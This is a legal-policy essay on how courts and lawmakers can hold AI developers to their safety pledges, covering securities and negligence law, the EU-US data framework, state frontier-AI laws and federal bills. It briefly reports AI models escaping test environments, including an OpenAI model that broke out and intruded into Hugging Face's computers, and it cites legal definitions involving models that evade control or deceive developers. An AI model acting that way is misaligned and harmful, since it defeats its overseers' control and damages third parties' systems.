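Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the unfair competition law that Kasky used, Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code. They argue that developing systems the companies cannot control violates California's policies on frontier AI, public nuisance and computer security (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They are not mainly accusing the companies of lying about safety, and they use the companies' warnings as evidence of the danger. They want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

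That request will be hard to win. California judges may decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy, and ordering a freeze on an entire industry's research comes close to that. A judge could much more easily handle a suit over one false statement about an audit, by ordering the company to correct it.

### What a company tells investors

Shareholders can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares, but courts have usually rejected suits based on a company's general claims to be ethical. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the insurer had published a code of ethics praising integrity and told investors that it had policies for complying with Medicare rules. The government then found serious failures and barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers, and the share price fell. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal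 of the suit, calling the statements in the code a "textbook example" of puffery.

The appeals court for the western states had reached a similar result in 2017. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its standards of business conduct before its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over his dealings with a contractor. Investors argued that the code had assured them that executives followed it. The court held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" because it describes how people should behave without promising that everyone does. If a code were such a promise, almost any misconduct at a company with one could become securities fraud. Courts would likewise read the Accord's "should" as aspirational.

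Courts have treated specific safety claims differently. Massey Energy told investors that it put safety first and that its accident rates were below the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 miners, and shareholders alleged that the reported rates were false. In 2012 a judge let their suit continue, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million. An AI developer that published the number of times its models had escaped from tests would be open to the same kind of claim if it left some out.

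Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which exposes it to a stricter rule under Section 11 of the Securities Act. People who buy shares sold under a registration statement can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving intent to deceive. The statutory safe harbor for predictions, which protects many statements by companies already on the market, does not cover initial public offerings. A sentence about future controls in Anthropic's offering documents would therefore have less protection than the same sentence in a later annual report.

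Wording a statement as a belief gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that an honest belief is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis, such as a lawyer's contrary advice. By the same reasoning, a company that told investors it believed its controls were robust could be liable if its audit team had just reported that they were not working.

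Disclosing a risk protects a company against lawsuits from its shareholders, but it can help other plaintiffs. Anthropic warned in a filing on 10 November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A shareholder who bought after reading that could hardly claim that the company had hidden the danger. Two days later, the plaintiffs in San Francisco cited the same warning in their complaint, as Athrappully notes.

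### Negligence and duties a company takes on

A person injured by an AI system may sue its developer for negligence, which requires proof that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the harm. In such a case, a pledge serves mainly as evidence. If six leading developers say that outside audits are critical and one of them skips the audits, a jury may weigh that statement in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts generally admit a company's own safety rules for the same purpose, but the rules do not define what care the law requires.

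Keeping a pledge is not a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tugs then carried working radios, but the appeals court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that met the "minimum" standards the Accord's signatories set for themselves could still be held liable if those standards were too low.

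A pledge can sometimes create a new duty. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers someone who undertakes a service for another that is necessary to protect third parties. If they perform it carelessly, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, they had taken over a duty that the other party owed, or someone relied on them.

The rule matters least for developers. A company whose agents damage a hospital's computers can face an ordinary negligence claim without any pledge, and California law already bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The rule matters more for people who would otherwise owe the public no duty of care. For example, an auditor might agree to check that a developer's test environment is sealed and do the job badly, and the developer might rely on its report. If a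 model then escapes and disables hospital equipment, injuring patients, they could argue that the auditor also owed them a duty of care.

It could also reach the meetings at which the signatories have promised to set standards. In 2000 a Washington State appeals court upheld a verdict against a trade association that had set the safety standard for a swimming pool and diving board where a young man was paralyzed in a dive. The association had kept recommending the standard despite evidence that some divers were at risk, and the court held that by setting it the association had taken on a duty to the people who used such pools. Courts in other states have refused to impose that duty on standard-setters, especially those with no control over the manufacturers.

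The duty extends only as far as the task the defendant took on, so an auditor who agreed to examine security would not be liable for bad medical advice. Most courts also require that the defendant started the work or that someone relied on the promise, and signing the Accord proves neither. Section 324A covers physical harm to people or property, so a company that loses money because a model stole its data would have trouble meeting that requirement. It is unclear whether altered files count as damaged property.

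### Whether liability discourages pledges

The main objection to all these claims is that they punish the companies that say the most. After the *Kasky* ruling, Nike declined to publish its next corporate responsibility report, citing the risk of lawsuits. Similarly, some courts have kept a company's internal safety rules out of evidence, reasoning that if a rule stricter than the law can be used against the company that wrote it, lawyers will advise their clients to write weaker ones.

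The Nike episode is also evidence against the objection. In 2005, after the lawsuit had settled and California's law had been narrowed, Nike resumed its reports and published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories. It had commercial reasons to publish, and AI developers do too. A hospital or bank choosing a model will ask about audits whether or not the law punishes a false answer.

The greater danger is that companies will make vaguer pledges rather than fewer. Under all these bodies of law, "we believe each company should" is safer for a company than "we have hired", so a careful lawyer will recommend the first. The Accord's wording already looks like the result of such advice.

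The objection is strongest against negligence claims based on a company's own ambitious rules. A developer that sets a standard well above its competitors' and narrowly misses it may still have been more careful than they were, and a jury should hear that comparison. The objection is weak against deception claims, because a developer can avoid liability by accurately describing what it has done. Weakening liability for deception would mainly help companies that claim audits they have not carried out, at the expense of competitors that paid for real ones.

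## A working combination: data transfers between Europe and the United States

More than 3,700 organizations have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets them receive personal data from Europe, according to a Commerce Department figure that Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Each has made a precise public promise that the FTC can enforce. The framework also contains a promise by the American government to limit its own surveillance. Both kinds of promise have force inside the United States, although the Senate approved no treaty and Congress passed no statute to create them.

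The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts the export of personal data. The simplest legal route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a foreign country protects data about as well as the EU does. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the Commission could approve only transfers to companies that accept additional rules. The Commission also needed limits on American intelligence agencies' access to the data, because a company cannot refuse a lawful order to hand it over.

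The two governments announced a deal in March 2022, and each then carried out its part under its own law.

| Piece | Who made it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Each company | That company, because the FTC treats a false certification as deception | The company, for data it receives later |
| Executive Order 14086 (October 2022) | President Biden | Intelligence agencies | Any president |
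| Review court regulation (October 2022) | Attorney General | The Justice Department | Attorney General |
| Adequacy decision (July 2023) | European Commission | EU member states | The Commission or the EU's Court of Justice |

The arrangement needed no new statute, because a president can direct the intelligence agencies and the FTC could already hold companies to their public statements.

### A company in Ohio

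Suppose a company in Ohio manages bookings for hotels in Austria. To join, it must fall under the authority of the FTC or the Transportation Department, a requirement that excludes most banks. It must rewrite its privacy policy to follow seven published principles, which require it, for example, to tell people why it collects their data, let them refuse certain new uses, and bind anyone it shares the data with to protect it. It must also answer complaints within 45 days and name an independent body that will hear unresolved ones free of charge.

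The company then certifies to the Commerce Department that it follows the principles, and the department adds it to a public list. An Austrian hotel has to check that list before it relies on the framework, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explained in *Adequacy decision* (2023). If the company is listed, the hotel can send it guests' records without additional safeguards, according to the European Commission (2023). Otherwise, the hotel would normally have to sign standard contractual clauses, model contracts approved by the Commission, and assess for itself whether American surveillance law undermines them.

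The company must renew its certification every year. If it lets the certification lapse but still advertises it, the statement is false and the FTC can charge it with deception. The FTC can also do so if the company stays on the list but sells guests' addresses in breach of the principles. The company may leave the framework, but it must keep protecting the data it received as a member, or else return or delete it.

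The FTC has enforced promises like these since 2009, when it accused a California business of falsely telling British shoppers that it had certified under Safe Harbor, the first version of the arrangement. Safe Harbor had begun nine years earlier. The agency brought 39 Safe Harbor cases, and about 20 more by the end of 2019 under Privacy Shield, the second version. More than 4,000 companies belonged to Safe Harbor when it ended, or roughly a hundred for every case.

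Most of the cases concerned companies that claimed a certification they had never obtained or had allowed to lapse. Investigators can easily catch such claims by comparing a company's website with the public list. Checking whether a certified company follows the principles takes far more work, and the FTC has seldom brought cases of that kind. One was its 2011 case against Google for using Gmail users' information to start a social network called Buzz. The figures show that a certification is enforceable, but they are weak evidence that most certified companies keep their promises.

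### A hotel guest in Vienna

Suppose a guest in Vienna discovers that the Ohio company has used her email address for advertising. She would normally complain to the company and then to its independent dispute body. She can also go to the Austrian data protection authority, which can refer the matter to American officials. If none of this works, she can demand binding arbitration, which can require the company to correct or delete her data but cannot award damages. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, said a company would have to ignore all these procedures before an individual complaint reached the FTC. That may be another reason the agency has brought so few cases.

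The guest also suspects that an American intelligence agency has read her bookings. In *Executive Order 14086* (2022), President Biden told the agencies to collect electronic intelligence only where it was "necessary to advance a validated intelligence priority", and in proportion to that priority. He listed twelve legitimate objectives, such as countering terrorism, and banned surveillance meant to suppress dissent or give American companies a commercial advantage. The president may add objectives, and may keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

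A European who challenged American surveillance in an ordinary U.S. court would probably fail, because plaintiffs there must show a concrete injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by American lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Under Biden's order, Europeans can bring a complaint without showing that anyone collected their data.

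Her complaint goes through two stages. The Austrian authority first confirms her identity and forwards the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence. The officer investigates with access to classified files and can require an agency to remedy a violation, for instance by deleting her data. Whatever the outcome, she receives the same sentence, which says that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or resulted in a decision requiring a remedy.

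She then has 60 days to apply to the Data Protection Review Court. *Data Protection Review Court* (2022), the regulation that created it, requires the Attorney General to appoint at least six judges from outside the government for renewable four-year terms. Three of them hear her case and choose a special advocate to argue for her interests. The advocate is not her lawyer and cannot tell her what is in the file. The intelligence agencies must obey the judges' decision. She receives the same fixed sentence again, which does not tell her whether anyone spied on her or whether she won. The Commerce Department must ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified anything about her case.

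*The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports that the review court had received only two complaints by May 2026. That is too few to judge the system by, and the secrecy would make it hard to judge even with hundreds of complaints.

The review court sits inside the Justice Department and exercises the Attorney General's authority. Even so, Biden's order gives private individuals more rights than most executive orders do. Its closing clause entitles them to submit complaints and have the court review the results, but creates no other enforceable right.

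Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, argue that the government must respect the independence of the review court's judges as long as the court's regulation is in force. They cite the *Accardi* deportation case and *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held the executive branch to a regulation giving the Watergate special prosecutor his independence. The review court's regulation allows the Attorney General to remove a judge only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Christakis and his co-authors had proposed such a design before Biden adopted it.

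They add that an Attorney General could repeal the regulation only through the same public, reasoned procedure required to adopt it. This offers limited protection. The department adopted the regulation without asking for public comment and put it into effect on the day of publication, because it concerned foreign affairs. A later Attorney General would have to give reasons for repealing it but could presumably move just as fast, and a president could revoke the order in a day.

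### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The commercial half of the framework is much older than the surveillance half. The Commission approved Safe Harbor in 2000, and companies certified that they followed its principles, much as they do now. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate.

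In *Schrems I* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's Safe Harbor decision. Safe Harbor bound only the companies, and its principles gave way whenever they conflicted with American national security requirements. The Commission had made no finding that any rules limited the surveillance or that Europeans had a legal remedy. The FTC could not have solved this by bringing more cases, since it has no authority over intelligence agencies.

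Privacy Shield followed in 2016. American officials gave written assurances about surveillance, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to receive complaints. The Court of Justice struck this version down in *Schrems II* (2020). It held that American surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce the limits in court. The ombudsperson was part of the State Department and could not make decisions that bound intelligence agencies. Biden's order responded to each of these objections by requiring surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and by providing for a review court whose decisions bind the agencies.

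Companies were still bound by what they had told the public after the adequacy decision was struck down. In January 2021, six months after *Schrems II*, the FTC settled with Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app, partly over charges that it had broken the Privacy Shield principles. But companies had much less reason to join Privacy Shield or stay in it, because membership no longer made transfers from Europe lawful.

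### Latombe's challenge and the privacy board

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the 2023 adequacy decision as an ordinary user of online services. He argued that the review court was not an independent tribunal established by law, because it depended on the executive, and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization from an independent body. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected both arguments. Christakis and colleagues explain that the General Court judged the review court's independence by the actual safeguards for its judges, not by whether a legislature had created it. The General Court also held that judicial review after bulk collection was enough. It noted that the Commission could amend or repeal the decision if American protections weakened, according to Agence Europe's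 *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*.

The General Court considered American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) pointed out that the Court of Justice had previously taken later developments into account. The difference matters because the Trump administration had disabled part of the system by the time of the General Court's ruling. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the case was still pending in late November 2026.

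The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member body that Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. Biden's order encourages the board to check each year whether the complaint system gets full access to information and whether agencies obey its rulings. Complainants cannot find this out themselves, so the board's reports would be Europeans' best evidence that the system works. The Attorney General must consult the board before appointing judges to the review court.

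In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to act. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a trial judge ruled that Trump had broken the law and ordered their reinstatement (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July, reasoning that Congress must explicitly restrict a president's power of removal and had not done so for this board (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*). In November 2026 the members' lawyer argued to a panel of the same court that later changes to the board's statute showed Congress wanted it to be independent (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

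The board's staff published a review of the agencies' surveillance policies in September 2025, but the loss of the quorum disrupted the annual review of the complaint system, according to *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026). The order forbids removing the review court's judges or the Civil Liberties Protection Officer without cause, but it does not protect board members in this way, and it only encourages the board to carry out reviews.

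### The FTC after Slaughter

The commercial half came under strain on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. The European Commission had relied on the commissioners' protection against removal when it approved the framework, and EU law makes an independent regulator one of the main considerations in an adequacy decision. The day after the ruling, Schrems's organization, noyb, wrote to the Commission in *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). A month later, in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, asked the Commission to assess whether the framework still worked.

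Greenstein saw no practical effect, because the FTC can still act against companies that break their public commitments. He is right about American law, but the question in Europe is whether the regulator is free from political control. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) suggested that Trump could restore that freedom with an executive order limiting his own power over the FTC's work on European data, though it doubted that either side had enough good faith. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said in November that the assessment was continuing and that she expected no serious consequences. Schrems was preparing another lawsuit.

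The review court is in a stronger position. Christakis and colleagues point out that the justices objected to Congress restricting a president, whereas the executive branch itself chose to limit the removal of the review court's judges. The justices also left open whether Congress may protect officials who act as judges. So a restraint the president accepts may now be harder to challenge in an American court than one Congress enacts, though the next president can abandon it more easily.

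If the Court of Justice struck down the adequacy decision because of the FTC, the hotel could still use standard contractual clauses, which do not depend on the agency. A ruling against the surveillance safeguards would be much worse for the hotel, because the clauses rely on them too. Exporters could also owe damages. In *Bindl v. Commission* (2025), the General Court ordered the Commission itself to pay a German website visitor 400 euros for unlawfully transferring his data to the United States.

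### What the AI pledges are missing

Four features made companies' voluntary promises enforceable here: specific principles, a public register, an existing enforcer and a commercial reward. The AI pledges have the same enforcer but very little of the other three features.

| Condition | Data Privacy Framework | Pledges of 2023 and 2024 | The Accord and the December 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
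| Specific principles | Yes, the same for every company | A few, such as publishing a risk framework before the Paris summit | A few, such as hiring an outside auditor |
| Public register | Yes, with yearly renewal and removal | Lists of signatories | A page of signatures |
| Existing enforcer | The FTC, for any false certification | The FTC, if a company misstates what it does | The FTC, if a company misstates what it does |
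| Commercial reward | Easier transfers of European data | None promised | None promised |

The missing register matters because a signatory of the Accord never has to certify that it is keeping its promises, so it can stay silent at little legal risk. If the Commerce Department listed developers that certified each year that an independent auditor had examined their newest models, a developer that stayed silent would drop off the list. Customers would notice, and an investigator could check a developer's advertising against the list in minutes.

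A register would accomplish little as long as the companies wrote the standards. A company cannot certify to a weaker version of the data principles because the two governments negotiated them, but a signatory of the Accord could set its own standards too low and truthfully certify that it met them. It is also harder to check whether controls on a model work than whether a company answered a complaint within 45 days.

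*Slaughter* also affects enforcement by the FTC. A president who is proud of the Accord may not want the agency to accuse a signatory of deception, and he can now remove a commissioner who insists on doing so. State attorneys general do not answer to him, and they could also sue over a false certification.

The reward would be the hardest of the four to supply. Companies certify under the data framework because it saves them money on transfers they already want to make. Federal contracts could provide a similar incentive for some AI developers. A foreign government could provide a larger one, for example by accepting an American audit in place of its own inspection before a model goes on sale. The developer would then have a reason to make an exact statement that the FTC could police. But a foreign court could withdraw the reward for reasons unrelated to whether the companies kept their word,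 as happened with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

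## Statutes that turn a company's own promises into duties

The FTC can punish a company that breaks its promises under the transatlantic data framework, but the company chose to make those promises. If an AI developer publishes nothing about safety, the agency has little to measure the developer's conduct against. California, New York and Illinois no longer let the largest AI developers choose whether to make promises about safety. Their laws require each of these developers to publish a document describing how it manages the most severe risks, and to follow it. The state can penalize a developer that lies about the document or departs from it, and legislators do not have to decide what a safe model looks like.

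California's legislature took the idea from the industry. In SB 53, the first of the three laws, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). President Biden's order used the same threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

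A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the point at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply beyond that point, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evade control.

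SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so the developer sets its own thresholds. But the developer must then "implement" and "comply with" what it wrote. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

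Suppose a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and the developer releases a model without that test. It has violated SB 53 even if it never mentions the omission, whereas the FTC would have to show that the omission misled consumers. If the developer also claims in its release report that outsiders tested the model, it commits a second violation. It could have avoided the first by amending its framework before the release, but it would have had to publish a reason.

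SB 53's ban on false statements extends beyond the framework. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement, in advertising or elsewhere, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A signatory of the White House Accord that falsely announced it had hired an auditor to check its controls on such risks could therefore owe California a penalty. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect wording such as "we believe each company should".

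Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every two hours in 2025. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about its models breaks the law without facing a fine under it. Members of the public cannot sue for a breach of the framework, but employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

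SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to remove a safeguard promised in the developer's published framework, the contract would probably prevail.

### The first disputes

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that can also work alone for long periods. A judge in such a case would have to interpret a document the defendant wrote. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but when a law imposes penalties, they tend to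 read it in the defendant's favor. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a framework.

California's most serious dispute with a developer began when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state opened an investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organizations and published its findings, according to CBS News's *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’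 AI agent hack* (2026) reported. Bonta stressed that Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

SB 53 only partly covers these facts. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The hack could still count if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Otherwise SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The state's better argument under that law would be that OpenAI did not follow its own framework, for example if it had promised monitoring that should have caught the model. OpenAI's assurance that it has strengthened its safeguards may also fall under the ban on misleading statements.

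### New York, Illinois and the auditors

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they aligned the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act's coverage now matches California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The amended act drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases but requires large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to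 them from 1 January 2027.

New York gave its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make rules and enforce the act, while California's emergency services office mostly receives reports. The department may be able to use its rulemaking power to demand more precise frameworks, though it cannot change the act itself.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that neither California nor New York has, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

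| Law | Framework duties begin | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General |

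*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois audit measures a company against its own standards. A developer with a weak framework can pass by following it. The audit is still useful because it makes broken promises much easier to discover, and the data transfer cases suggest that officials seldom look for them unprompted.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may audit AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems and models. The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, written before the final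 amendments, described the verification organizations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system exceeds minimum legal requirements. AI safety groups supported the legislation, and technology trade associations opposed it.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. But the Accord never defined "independent auditor", and California's registry will give customers and judges a definition to compare with the auditor a signatory chose. Developers must also find auditors for Illinois by 2028, so the registry may become useful quickly.

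Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (reported in Dougherty 2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so the laws have become close to a national standard without an act of Congress.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act starts with binding duties and leaves the details to a voluntary document. All providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

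The EU's AI Act does not specify how providers of general-purpose AI models should meet most of their duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that signs may use the code to show that it meets its duties under the act, while one that refuses must show this another way. The Commission warned that companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information.

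Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta still had the same duties under the act, but it had to devise its own way to show compliance.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the limit is $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

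Signing the code gives a company some protection, because the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The White House pledges offered nothing comparable. European law also sets a minimum for what a company can promise, since a framework that satisfied the company but did not reduce systemic risks would still breach the act.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would write similar duties into federal law. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), copies much of SB 53, including the published framework and the definition of catastrophic risk. It also fills several gaps in the California law.

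- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer decide alone how little to promise.
- Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.
- Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably cover the Hugging Face hack.
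- Penalties of up to $1 million would apply to each day of a violation, and state attorneys general who opted in could seek them too.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements. It would penalize a developer only for false statements in certain documents that it requires, such as the registration statement or the report accompanying a new model, while SB 53 also covers a misleading press release. State consumer law would still apply to the press release. For the model report, the bill would require proof that the developer knew the statement was false, which SB 53 does not. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verification organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured patient could sue such an organization only for willful misconduct, not for a careless inspection.

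Under a separate provision, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. No federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. In June 2026 the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If the bill became law, a president who forced a suspension over such a risk without using the new procedure would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, which is Justice Jackson's third category.

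Under the bill, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill's wording is less clear. A state could argue that a duty already in force is not "new", and a court might agree if it gave more weight to the text than to the sponsors' explanation. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

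Supporters want one standard instead of fifty, as does Order 14365. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, and unions and some safety groups objected to it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

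Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill. Politico revealed in October that the company was showing a draft to members of Congress, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarized it. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and pay registered outside evaluators, whose fees could not depend on the result. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

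Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would not cover a model likely to kill a few people. The criticism is fair, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The bills differ more in who decides and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act at once and courts ordinarily review only the final order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the Anthropic draft was weaker on emergency powers and gave almost no rulemaking authority. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse those powers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that worry more than hypothetical, though waiting for a judge's approval could delay action by days in a real emergency.

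The Anthropic draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and critics doubted that its draft was strong enough to qualify. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording.

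### Promising less, and writing the standard

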